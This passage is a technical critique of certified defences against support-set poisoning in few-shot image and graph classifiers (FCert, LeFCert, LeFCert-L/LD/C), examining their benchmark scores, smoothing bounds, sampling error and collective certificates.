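The other two image datasets have no equally good match. LeFCert's tieredImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, like miniImageNet, but its classes differ from those in miniImageNet, where names alone scored 99.38%. For birds, published zero-shot scores depend heavily on the setup. *A streamlined Approach to Multimodal Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning for Fine-Grained Datasets* (2024) reports 44.4% for CLIP, less than half the 91.96% in the table, in a test with many more species at once. Neither figure is a 5-way score. Birds are still the more interesting case for LeFCert because the examples worked better than the names there, so a user who ignores the examples loses some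 clean accuracy.

The graph datasets allow a rougher comparison. For these, LeFCert uses GraphCLIP, a model that matches a paper and its neighbours in the citation network with a sentence such as "This paper belongs to {class}". *GraphCLIP* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports a zero-shot accuracy of 67.31% on Cora, with seven topics, and 63.13% on CiteSeer, with six. LeFCert chose among only five topics in each task. Its clean accuracy on Cora was 79%, so the examples may well have helped. Its certified accuracy was 63% at T = 2 and 27% at T = 4, both below what class names alone achieved on the harder seven-topic task. On CiteSeer, it scored 65% without poisoning and 62% at T = 1. The mix of topics and the details of the model differ between the two papers, so we can't reliably find the exact T at which names alone overtake LeFCert, but they probably do better on both datasets by T =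 3.

Because an attacker can alter the support set, it is worth using only where it improves clean accuracy. On everyday classes it seems to add little useful information. Where it does help, as with birds and perhaps with Cora, LeFCert is more accurate than class names alone when nobody attacks, and it can certify many of its answers against small attacks.

### The test of λ

Lai and colleagues varied λ to see how much the class names matter. At λ = 0 the name term disappears and LeFCert becomes FCert, since summing a fixed number of distances ranks the classes the same way as averaging them. Both clean and certified accuracy dropped significantly at that setting. At other values the scores weren't sensitive to λ, which the researchers take as a sign that λ is easy to tune. They used one value for all the image datasets, but the value for graphs is about 36 times smaller.

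This is good evidence that names help, but it doesn't measure what the examples contribute, because the test removes only the names. A very large λ would make the image term negligible, but the score would still depend on the examples through the multiplier, so the result wouldn't be a zero-shot classifier and an attacker could still change it.

The lack of sensitivity to λ has two possible explanations. Names and examples may usually give the same answer, so the blend hardly matters, or the names may determine nearly every answer over the range tested. Radford and colleagues saw the second when they penalised a few-shot classifier for moving away from the zero-shot one. Tuning often selected a penalty so strong that the result was "just" the zero-shot classifier. Reporting zero-shot accuracy on the same episodes would help show which explanation applies to LeFCert.

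### Trimming also changes the weight of the names

Lai and colleagues find that maximal trimming is best, but their formula makes this result hard to interpret. Trimming shrinks the image term, which is a sum over the remaining distances, while the name term stays about the same size because it contains an average. More trimming therefore also gives more weight to the names.

The mismatch appears early in their derivation. The first version of the score uses the class average of the examples, but the next line replaces it with a sum and leaves out the division by K. Dividing the final score by K − 2K' doesn't change which class wins, and it shows the weight of the name term relative to the average image distance. For λ = 25 and K = 10:

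| Discarded at each end (K') | Distances left | Relative weight of the name term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 12.5 |

Going from no trimming to the maximum makes the class names count five times as much. Clean accuracy might improve for that reason alone, even if trimming itself had no effect or was slightly harmful. The number of examples also changes how much the names count. With maximal trimming, nine examples leave one distance and ten leave two, so adding a tenth example halves the weight of the names.

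If the scores hardly change over a fivefold range in the test of λ, the side effect is small and the finding about trimming stands. Trimming probably does help certified accuracy, since Wang and colleagues found that it did in FCert, which has no name term. The doubt is mostly about clean accuracy, which trimming could lower while the extra weight on the names hides the loss. Replacing the sum with an average, or scaling λ with the number of distances left, would separate the effect of trimming from that of the extra weight.

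### When class names fail

Some tasks have no useful class names. Omniglot's classes have names like "Tagalog character 1", in which the number is arbitrary, and CLIP did little better than guessing with them. Radford and colleagues found that the released versions of a flower dataset and a traffic sign dataset contained only class numbers, so they had to find the names themselves. A factory that sorts parts into "defect type A" and "defect type B" also lacks useful class names.

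Other names are ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for the crane that is a bird and the crane that is a construction machine, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. A longer description, such as "a boxer, a type of pet", often fixes this. It helps less if the term or the kind of picture was rare in the training data. CLIP scored only 23.21% on fungi, whose labels are scientific names, and Radford and colleagues found that names alone worked poorly for satellite images and for tumours in lymph node tissue. In *Proto-CLIP* (2023), an early version of CLIP classified 37.52% of satellite images correctly using names alone, while a method that also used a few examples got between 61% and 84%, depending on how many. In *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025), which tested models on types of archive page, zero-shot accuracy averaged 35.69% across several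 sets of descriptions.

New classes may be harder still. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, argue that CLIP's training data almost certainly covered the classes in the standard benchmarks, so good scores there are weak evidence of how well it would handle an emerging disease or a new kind of harmful content. They altered CLIP's weights to erase what it had learned about the test classes, then tested 13 few-shot methods on the altered model. Accuracy fell by 55% on average, and CoOp, a well-known method that tunes the prompt, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. These results may exaggerate the problem, because zero-shot accuracy after the erasure was 0.035%. That is worse than guessing, so the class names had become misleading and not just uninformative. However, Kravets and colleagues saw a similar trend in models trained from scratch without the test classes.

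With a large λ, misleading class names can outweigh the examples. If the query's distances to the two names in the worked example are swapped, so that it is 0.80 from the correct name and 0.70 from the wrong one, the true class scores 14.50 and the rival 13.35. LeFCert then picks the rival, although four of the true class's five examples are closer to the query than any rival example. It also certifies this wrong answer at T = 2. FCert, which ignores the names, would classify the query correctly.

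LeFCert can misclassify a query that the class names alone and the examples alone would both classify correctly. Suppose the true class has an obscure name, and the median distance from its examples to that name is 0.80. The rival has a familiar name, and its median is 0.70. A query lies at 0.78 from the correct name and 0.82 from the wrong one, so a zero-shot classifier gets it right. With the same image distances as before, FCert gets it right too. But LeFCert gives the true class 0.30 + 25 × 0.80 × 0.78 = 15.90 and the rival 0.75 + 25 × 0.70 × 0.82 = 15.10, and picks the rival because its score is lower. The obscure name raises the true class's score twice, through its distance from the query and its distance from the examples. LeFCert's high clean accuracy on the image benchmarks suggests that this is rare when all the names are common words. It could happen more often in a task that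 mixes everyday names with technical ones.

A user who doubts the class names can lower λ, or set it to zero and fall back on FCert. But λ has to be chosen using trusted data or prior knowledge, because the proof assumes it is fixed. If the user tunes λ on the support set, an attacker who alters those examples may also be able to change λ, and the certificate no longer covers the attack.

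## Certificates for small image changes and for shared attack budgets

FCert and basic LeFCert assume an attacker who can replace a support picture with any other and choose new replacements for every query. Lai and colleagues also built versions of LeFCert for weaker attackers. LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD assume that each altered picture stays close to the original, as in clean-label attacks. LeFCert-C assumes that the attacker must use the same poisoned support set against all queries. LeFCert-C has higher certified accuracy than basic LeFCert, as expected with a weaker attacker, but LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD often score lower because they have to add noise to the pictures.

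### Averaging over noisy copies

An encoder may respond to a tiny change in a picture with a large jump in the vector, which is what feature collision exploits. Randomized smoothing can limit such jumps if the user averages the encoder's vectors, instead of a classifier's answers, over many noisy copies of a picture. For an encoder $g$ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed encoder is

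$$g_s(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,g(x+\varepsilon)\,].$$

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved that if every vector from $g$ has length 1, then

$$\|g_s(x)-g_s(x')\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|_2, \qquad L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}} .$$

This is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. With σ = 1, the Lipschitz constant L is about 0.80, so changing a picture by 0.1 moves its smoothed vector by at most 0.08.

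This is because two similar pictures have mostly the same noisy copies. At a distance of 0.1 and σ = 1, the two distributions of noisy copies share 96% of their probability, so only the other 4% can make the average encoder outputs differ. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the averages differ by at most 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. This bound holds for any encoder whose outputs have length 1.

Pautov and colleagues use the bound to protect the query and trust the support set. They measure how far the query's smoothed vector lies from the border between the two nearest class averages, then divide by L to find how much an attacker could change the query image without changing the predicted class. Lai and colleagues apply the same bound to the support images instead.

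### From the bound to a certificate

In LeFCert-L, an attacker may alter T support images, each by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$. The proof requires the labels to stay unchanged. An altered image's vector moves by at most $Lr$, so its distances to the query and to the class name each change by at most $Lr$.

LeFCert-L finds the highest score a class can reach after $t$ alterations by trying every choice of $t$ examples from the class's K. For each choice, it adds $Lr$ to both distances of the chosen examples, sorts and trims the two lists again, and computes the score. With ten examples per class, there are at most 252 choices for any $t$. Altering the same examples in both lists also removes one source of slack in basic LeFCert, whose proof lets the attacker alter different examples in each list.

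Suppose the distances in the ten-distance task come from a smoothed encoder, and ignore the class names. The median distance is 0.30 for the true class and 0.75 for the rival. If the attacker alters all ten pictures by at most 0.1 each, the true class's median can rise only to 0.38 and the rival's can fall only to 0.67, so the label stays the same. The certificate therefore holds for every T, whereas FCert could certify at most two arbitrary replacements. The attacker can no longer swap dog and cat pictures, which is the attack that limits other methods, because such a small change can't turn one into the other.

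### How small the permitted change is

Lai and colleagues set σ to 1.0 and $r$ to 0.1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each number may change by

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.00026 .$$

One grey level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so this change is about a fifteenth of a level. A file that stores whole grey levels can't record it. The attacker could instead change only 650 of the 150,528 numbers, by one level each. Saving a photograph as a JPEG usually changes it far more than that.

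Researchers who attack image models normally allow much larger changes than LeFCert-L's $r$ of 0.1. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, tested attacks that could change every pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. On a picture of this size, that is a Euclidean distance of up to 24.3, or 243 times $r$. They also ran attacks with Euclidean budgets from 0.5 to 16, the smallest of which is five times $r$.

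A larger $r$ wouldn't help without more noise. At σ = 1, the bound becomes useless at about $r$ = 2.5, where it allows a movement of 2, the greatest possible distance between two such vectors. To keep the movement at 0.08 for a change of 24.3, σ would have to be 243, which would make any picture unrecognisable. Even at σ = 1, the noise is as large as the whole range from black to white.

### What the noise does to the scores

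LeFCert-LD tries to repair the damage from the noise by cleaning each noisy copy before it goes to the encoder. It does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. The Lipschitz bound still holds because the cleaning step and the encoder together count as one encoder whose vectors have length 1.

Lai and colleagues tested the variants on 5-way 10-shot tasks. T is the total number of altered images, and the figures are percentages. In the LeFCert rows, the attacker can replace an image with any other, but in the LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD rows, the attacker can only make changes of up to 0.1.

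| Dataset | Method | Clean | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-L | 76 | 70 | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-LD | 68 | 52 | 38 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-L | 84 | 66 | 42 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-LD | 96 | 94 | 74 | 62 | 48 | 28 |
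| CUB (birds) | LeFCert | 96 | 94 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CUB (birds) | LeFCert-L | 80 | 70 | 48 | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| CUB (birds) | LeFCert-LD | 90 | 80 | 70 | 54 | 28 | 22 |

Up to T = 3, basic LeFCert has the highest score in every column, even though it faces the stronger attacker. Its certificates also cover small changes, since a slightly altered picture is one of the replacements it allows for. A user who expects at most three altered pictures therefore gains nothing from either variant. The variants can help at T = 5, where basic LeFCert can't certify anything, but only if they score above the 20% that a constant answer gets in a 5-way task. On CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-LD is just above 20% at T = 5 and well below it at T = 7.

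The drop from 98% to 68% on CIFAR-FS is the clearest loss of clean accuracy that Lai and colleagues report. However, both classifiers in this comparison are certifiable, and they differ in more than noise. Basic LeFCert uses cosine distances and λ = 25, while the variants use Euclidean distances and λ = 0.4, which gives class names much less weight. In the previous section's worked example, class names accounted for 81% of the gap between the true class and the rival. With the variants' settings, they would account for about 9% before any smoothing.

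FCert, which doesn't use names, is therefore a useful second baseline. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 88%, so the noise and the cleaning step probably lowered LeFCert-LD's accuracy there by between 20 and 30 points. On birds, FCert and LeFCert both scored 96%, 6 points above LeFCert-LD, which is a difference of three of the 50 queries. On tieredImageNet, LeFCert-LD's 96% lies between FCert's 92% and LeFCert's 98%, so the noise did not clearly lower accuracy.

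The diffusion model recovered accuracy lost to noise on tieredImageNet and birds, as Lai and colleagues say it can, but on CIFAR-FS clean accuracy was lower with it than without it. One likely reason is that CIFAR-FS pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so heavy noise leaves little from which to reconstruct the object, and the model may produce a clean picture of something else. Another is that Lai and colleagues had to train their own model for CIFAR-FS, while for the other two datasets they used one trained on ImageNet. Because tieredImageNet is drawn from ImageNet, that model's training data included the test classes and probably many of the same pictures, so 96% may be optimistic for a user whose classes are new.

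Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) also use smoothing in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*. They add noise to a whole training set, clean it with a diffusion model and train a classifier on the result. Repeating this many times and taking a vote gives a certificate against small changes to the training images. Clean accuracy again depended on the amount of noise, ranging from 92% to 58% across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers they trained.

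They also ran feature collision against classifiers that reuse a pretrained network. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and clean accuracy was 93.6%. With noise of 0.1, the attack never succeeded and clean accuracy was 93.3%. With noise of 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 79.9%. A little noise stopped this attack with little loss of accuracy, but proving robustness to every attack requires more noise, which lowers accuracy further.

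The newest work on smoothed encoders, by Xia and colleagues, protects queries, as the work of Pautov and colleagues did. Xia and colleagues smoothed CLIP and two similar encoders with noise of 0.5. They left the encoders unchanged but trained a small denoiser in front of each and a module behind it that corrects the vectors. In a test on 50 ImageNet classes, the classifier using CLIP had a clean accuracy of 95.9% and a certified accuracy of 86.7% for a permitted change of zero, 79.0% for 0.25 and 50.0% for 1.0. Without the denoiser and the correcting module, certified accuracy for a change of 1.0 was only 6.6%. With SigLIP 2, a more recent encoder, clean accuracy was 97.7%, and certified accuracy for the same three changes was 91.3%, 85.6% and 64.0%.

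These certificates cover changes ten times as large as those in LeFCert-L, but they don't cover poisoned support sets. Better encoders and denoisers would probably help with poisoned support sets too, since the same noise harms few-shot classifiers. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), single components such as an image encoder are easiest to certify, while a whole model that combines images with text and generates answers remains difficult to certify.

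### Does the sampling error invalidate the certificates?

The Lipschitz bound holds only for the true average, which would take infinitely many noisy copies to compute. Lai and colleagues use 1,000 per picture, so their computed vector differs somewhat from the true average, and a valid certificate has to allow for the difference.

They propose to do this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent numbers is likely to be from its expected value. If the numbers lie in a range of width 2, the error exceeds

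$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most α. For $n$ = 1,000 and α = 0.001, $t$ is about 0.12. They add and subtract $t$ from the distance between two averaged vectors.

This step isn't justified as it stands, because the distance between two averages isn't the same as the average distance. Suppose half of a picture's noisy copies have the vector (1, 0) and the other half have (−1, 0), while the class name has the vector (0, 1). Every copy is 1.41 away from the name, so the average distance is also 1.41. But the average of the copies' vectors is (0, 0), which is 1 away from the name. Hoeffding's inequality would give a range around 1.41, but LeFCert-L needs a range around 1.

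Pautov and colleagues, whose theorem Lai and colleagues use, warned about this problem. To avoid it, they split the noisy copies into two independent groups, subtract the class average from each group's average vector, and take the dot product of the two results. The expected value of this dot product is the squared distance they want. If the ranges for the two nearest classes still overlap, they draw more copies, up to 500,000, and abstain if that isn't enough.

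A version of Hoeffding's inequality for vectors also repairs the argument. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) states a classical one. A vector of length 1 is at most 2 away from its expected value, and with that limit the inequality gives an error of up to 0.25 for 1,000 copies and α = 0.001. A sharper result follows from the method in *Efficient and principled score estimation with Nyström kernel exponential families* (2017), which considers how much a single copy can shift the average. For vectors of length 1, the error is then at most

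$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.15 .$$

The query and the support picture both have such an error, so the distance between them could be off by 0.30, almost four times the 0.08 that the attacker can cause. In the ten-distance task, a certificate would require the medians to differ by 2 × (0.08 + 0.30) = 0.76, but they differ by only 0.45. With 100,000 copies per picture, the errors would be a tenth as large, and a gap of 0.22 would be enough.

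The published scores may not include any allowance for sampling error. The algorithm that Lai and colleagues print for LeFCert-L adds only $Lr$ to the distances, and they don't state which α they used. The actual errors are probably much smaller than these worst-case limits, since the typical error of an averaged vector is at most about 0.03. The scores in the table may therefore be close to what exact averages would give. But they are estimates of certified accuracy, and a proof with a stated risk of error would need many more noisy copies or a more efficient calculation.

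### One poisoned support set for all queries

LeFCert-C doesn't limit how much the attacker can change each image, and it requires no added noise. It makes a weaker assumption, that the attacker must use the same set of alterations against every query. Poisoning normally works this way because the user builds one classifier from one support set.

Suppose the attacker may alter three of the birdwatcher's photographs. One query is labeled "robin" and another "wren". Changing the first label requires altering three robin photographs, and changing the second requires altering three wren photographs. Neither label has a certificate at T = 3, so neither counts toward ordinary certified accuracy. But the attacker would need six alterations to change both, so at least one label stays the same.

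To count such cases, let $b_i(a)$ be 1 if the bounds can't rule out that attack $a$ changes the label of query $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_a \sum_i b_i(a) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_a b_i(a) .$$

A collective certificate counts the most labels that a single attack might change across all queries. An ordinary certificate lets the attacker pick a new attack for each query, so its count is never smaller. A collective certificate can therefore only raise the certified share or leave it the same. Unlike an ordinary certificate, it guarantees how many labels survive without identifying all of them.

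LeFCert-C lists every way to divide T alterations among the classes, counts the labels that might change under each division, and takes the highest count. With five classes and T = 4, there are only 126 divisions. Lai and colleagues tested it on a single support set per dataset, with 100 queries per class. The figures are certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | LeFCert, T = 2 | LeFCert-C, T = 2 | LeFCert, T = 4 | LeFCert-C, T = 4 |
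|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 99 | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| tieredImageNet | 93 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| Cora | 50 | 58 | 24 | 41 |
| CiteSeer | 51 | 59 | 15 | 31 |

On tieredImageNet at T = 4, the share of queries without a guarantee falls from 29% to 15%. Both methods use the same classifier, so clean accuracy does not change. At T = 5, both score zero on all four datasets because the underlying bounds still do not extend that far. With only one support set per dataset, we can't tell how much the gain would vary from task to task.

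LeFCert-C's count still gives the attacker too much freedom. When it checks a query, it uses the division's number of alterations for the predicted class but lets every rival class have all the remaining alterations at once. If the division puts four alterations into the robin class, a query labelled "wren" still faces four in the finch class and four in the thrush class. Any label that an attacker could change by altering rival pictures alone therefore counts as lost, even under a division that alters nothing. All the gains in the table come from labels that change only if the attacker also alters pictures of the predicted class. Using the division's number for each rival as well would be just as valid and would probably certify more.

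The bounds also don't account for which pictures the attacker alters or how. LeFCert-C uses the worst case for each query separately, but the same attack may not be the worst for every query. The four robin pictures nearest to one query may not be the nearest to another, and a replacement very close to one query may be far from another.

### Earlier collective certificates

Jia, Liu and colleagues had already certified several queries together for radius nearest neighbours, which works like the radius rule described earlier. They grouped queries with different predicted labels. If the attacker removes a robin picture, only the query predicted to be a robin loses a vote for its predicted label, so the attacker has to divide the removals among the queries in a group. With 1,000 poisoned examples on handwritten digits, certifying queries together raised certified accuracy by 15.1%. Like LeFCert-C,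 the method lets the attacker use the full budget to help the rivals of every query.

The argument doesn't work for kNN, where an example that moves close to the query pushes another out of the k nearest. The predicted label can therefore lose votes even if the attacker changes none of that label's examples.

For bagging, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, record which classifiers trained on each example, then search for the set of alterations that could change the most predictions at once. If the calculation finishes, the result is exact, given the recorded votes and the assumption that one altered example gives the attacker full control of any classifier trained on it. The problem is NP-hard, so for large test sets they split the queries into small groups, solve each one and add up the results. This gives a valid but more cautious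 answer, because it allows the attacker a different attack for each group.

On CIFAR-10, with training data split among 50 classifiers by a hash rule, the collective certificate reduced the number of predictions that an attack might change by 26.6% at the smallest budget tested and by 10.3% at the largest. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of attacks that are possible with more alterations, which makes it easier to find one that changes most of the vulnerable predictions. LeFCert-C shows the opposite trend on tieredImageNet, where the reduction grows from a quarter at T = 1 to almost half at T = 4. But T = 4 is a small budget, and it is the largest that LeFCert-C can handle in this setting.

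## What the published benchmark scores show

On two datasets of general photographs, LeFCert gives correct and certified answers to more than 90% of queries when an attacker can alter three of the 50 support examples. FCert does so for 70% to 72% of queries. Both drop to zero when the attacker can alter five examples. The ranking of the two methods is fairly reliable, but the exact percentages are not, because most come from only 50 queries.

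### Datasets and protocols

Wang and colleagues tested FCert on three image datasets and one text dataset. Lai and colleagues tested LeFCert on the same image datasets and on two citation networks.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | Small photographs of everyday things | 60,000 images | 100, of which 20 for testing |
| tieredImageNet | Photographs from ImageNet | 779,165 images | 608, of which 160 for testing |
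| CUB200-2011 | Photographs of birds | 11,745 images | 200, of which 30 for testing |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts from online discussion groups | about 18,000 posts | 20 |
| Cora | Scientific papers linked by citations | 2,708 papers | 7 |
| CiteSeer | Scientific papers linked by citations | 3,186 papers | 6 |

The image datasets set some classes aside for testing so that researchers can train an encoder on the others. FCert and LeFCert use existing encoders, so both teams needed only the test classes.

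By default, Lai and colleagues used five randomly drawn classes per episode, with ten support examples and one query per class. They ran ten episodes, for a total of 50 queries. Wang and colleagues ran 20 episodes, also with one query per class, for a total of 100 queries in a 5-way task and 300 in a 15-way task.

Lai and colleagues also used a collective protocol, with one episode and 100 queries per class (although a caption in their paper gives 100 in total). They designed it for LeFCert-C, but it also provides a second set of scores for FCert and basic LeFCert. In both protocols, T is the total number of altered examples, so all these scores are for the group attack.

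### The main scores

The table gives the scores from 5-way 10-shot tasks, in percent. The last column is the certification gap at T = 3, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | T = 1 | T = 3 | Gap at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | kNN | 80 | 76 | 48 | 32 |
| CIFAR-FS | DPA | 88 | 86 | 60 | 28 |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88 | 84 | 72 | 16 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 2 |
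| tieredImageNet | kNN | 82 | 76 | 56 | 26 |
| tieredImageNet | DPA | 88 | 82 | 66 | 22 |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 22 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 6 |
| CUB (birds) | kNN | 86 | 78 | 46 | 40 |
| CUB (birds) | DPA | 94 | 92 | 66 | 28 |
| CUB (birds) | FCert | 96 | 88 | 66 | 30 |
| CUB (birds) | LeFCert | 96 | 94 | 84 | 12 |
| Cora | kNN | 74 | 58 | 20 | 54 |
| Cora | DPA | 75 | 57 | 26 | 49 |
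| Cora | FCert | 71 | 65 | 31 | 40 |
| Cora | LeFCert | 79 | 69 | 45 | 34 |
| CiteSeer | kNN | 59 | 49 | 9 | 50 |
| CiteSeer | DPA | 65 | 52 | 16 | 49 |
| CiteSeer | FCert | 53 | 47 | 19 | 34 |
| CiteSeer | LeFCert | 65 | 62 | 49 | 16 |

LeFCert has the smallest gap on every dataset. On CIFAR-FS, its accuracy drops from 98% to 96%, a difference of one query out of 50, while FCert's drops from 88% to 72%. Both methods have larger gaps on birds, probably because many species look alike, so correct answers more often win by a narrow margin.

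FCert's lead over DPA is smaller than one might expect from its design. At T = 1, DPA scored two points higher on CIFAR-FS and four points higher on birds, and at T = 3 the two methods tied on birds. These differences amount to one or two queries. The scores come from the group attack, under which FCert can tolerate no more poisoned examples than a vote can. FCert's main structural advantage appears when the attacker may alter examples in every class, which Lai and colleagues did not test.

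DPA's scores may also be too high. Lai and colleagues say that a hash function divides the training data into parts, but they assume that an altered example affects only one part. If they hashed the content of each example, an alteration can affect two parts, and some of DPA's certificates are invalid.

All four methods score zero at T = 5, regardless of the images. With ten examples per class, kNN and DPA can't reach the lead of more than ten votes that T = 5 requires. FCert can't certify predictions beyond T = 4, and in practice neither can LeFCert.

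The main image results omit T = 4, just below this ceiling, but the collective protocol includes it. On CIFAR-FS at T = 4, LeFCert still scored 90%, while FCert fell from 85% without poisoning to 37%. On tieredImageNet, LeFCert scored 71% and FCert 49%.

### FCert against undefended classifiers

Lai and colleagues report no results for an undefended classifier, so readers can't tell how much clean accuracy they would lose by choosing a certifiable one. Wang and colleagues did compare FCert with ProtoNet and linear probing, in 36 comparisons covering three image datasets, three task sizes from 5-way 5-shot to 15-way 15-shot, two encoders (CLIP and DINOv2) and both kinds of attack.

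Without poisoning, FCert was about as accurate as the two undefended classifiers. With poisoning, its certified accuracy was higher than that of kNN, DPA and bagging, and higher than the undefended classifiers' accuracy under the feature collision attack. Wang and colleagues published these scores as curves rather than numbers, and with 100 queries per 5-way test, a loss of a few points would be hard to see.

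A result from another paper suggests the loss is small on birds. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) ran 600 5-way 5-shot tasks with CLIP and found that logistic regression, a form of linear probing, was 96.85% accurate. FCert's 96% is close, but FCert had ten examples per class instead of five, and the versions of CLIP may differ.

Wang and colleagues also tried two more elaborate undefended classifiers. One trains a small neural network on the vectors, and the other retrains the whole encoder along with a linear classifier. Neither did better than FCert under attack. Retraining the encoder sometimes gave poor accuracy because the model overfitted the few support examples.

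On newsgroup posts, FCert again did better than both the undefended classifiers and the older certified ones, under both attacks. The attack on the undefended classifiers was cruder here because the text encoders run behind online interfaces, which provide no access to the gradients an attacker would use to optimise a post. In the individual attack, Wang and colleagues replaced some posts on the correct topic with posts on another. The cruder attack doesn't weaken the case for FCert, since a better one might have lowered the undefended scores further.

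### Why the graph scores are lower

All four methods do much worse on the citation networks. At T = 3 on CiteSeer, kNN, DPA and FCert all score below the 20% that a classifier would get in a 5-way task by always choosing the same class. LeFCert scores 49%, but at T = 4 it falls to 25% on CiteSeer and 27% on Cora.

Lai and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between images and graphs. The likely reason is that GraphCLIP separates topics less clearly than CLIP separates kinds of objects, because papers on neighbouring topics cite each other and use similar words. Weaker separation causes more wrong answers and makes the right ones easier to overturn, since an attacker needs only a few alterations to close a small difference in distance.

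FCert's clean accuracy on CiteSeer was 53%, compared with 59% for kNN and 65% for DPA. This is the clearest sign in either paper that trimming can reduce accuracy when classes overlap. With ten examples and maximal trimming, FCert averages only the two middle distances in each class. DPA uses all ten examples, so its votes may average out more of the noise. But DPA's classifiers also work differently from FCert, so trimming may not explain the whole 12-point gap.

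### What happens when someone tunes the methods

Lai and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against certified accuracy as they varied k for kNN and the number of parts for DPA. For both methods, they say that higher values allow larger certificates but tend to lower clean accuracy.

If DPA splits ten examples per class into two equal parts, each part's vote is based on five examples per class, but nothing is certified even if both parts agree. With five parts, each vote is based on two examples per class, and DPA can certify at most T = 2. With ten parts, each vote is based on one example per class, and DPA can certify at most T = 4. In kNN, raising k from 3 to 9 raises the largest possible certificate from T = 1 to T = 4, but the additional neighbours are further from the query and more likely to belong to another class.

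FCert and LeFCert, which both use trimming, had their highest certified accuracy at maximal trimming, with no clear loss of clean accuracy, although in LeFCert this setting also gives class names more weight. Trimming may reduce clean accuracy less than DPA's splitting does because FCert ranks all ten distances before it picks the middle ones, whereas each of DPA's classifiers uses only a minority of the examples.

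LeFCert's lead over FCert grew when Lai and colleagues added classes or examples per class. Adding classes creates more wrong classes that could overtake the correct one, and the class names help to tell them apart.

### How much the scores could be off

Chance can change the score a lot on a test with 50 queries. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true score if the test were repeated many times.

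The textbook formula works badly here, giving a range from 91% to 101% for 48 correct and certified answers out of 50. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of language models, which raise the same statistical problem. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which never goes above 100%, or a Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores.

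These are the Wilson intervals for certified accuracy at T = 3, in percent:

| Dataset | LeFCert | Interval | FCert | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 96 | 87 to 99 | 72 | 58 to 83 |
| tieredImageNet | 92 | 81 to 97 | 70 | 56 to 81 |
| CUB (birds) | 84 | 71 to 92 | 66 | 52 to 78 |

LeFCert's lead on CIFAR-FS is too large to plausibly be luck. If both methods faced the same 50 queries, FCert failed to give a correct and certified answer to 14 of them and LeFCert failed on two. The least favourable case for LeFCert is that these failures don't overlap, so that LeFCert did better on 14 queries and FCert on two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. On birds, the least favourable case is a split of 17 to 8, which would occur about 11% of the time, so the lead there is less certain.

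The same test is inconclusive for clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS. The difference between 98% and 88% is five queries, and chance would produce a difference that large between 6% and 13% of the time. In the collective protocol, however, LeFCert scored 99% and FCert 85%, so luck with the queries probably doesn't explain the difference.

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than calculated here because the five queries in an episode share a support set, so one bad set of examples can cause several wrong answers. If the correlation between answers in the same episode were 0.1, 50 queries would give only about as much information as 36 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring this kind of grouping makes intervals too narrow, and that the standard correction doesn't fully fix this in small tests.

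### Two scores for the same method

Lai and colleagues report FCert's certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS at T = 3 as 72% in one table, based on ten episodes with five queries each, and as 61% in another, based on the single episode of the collective protocol. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the interval around 72% extends down to 58%.

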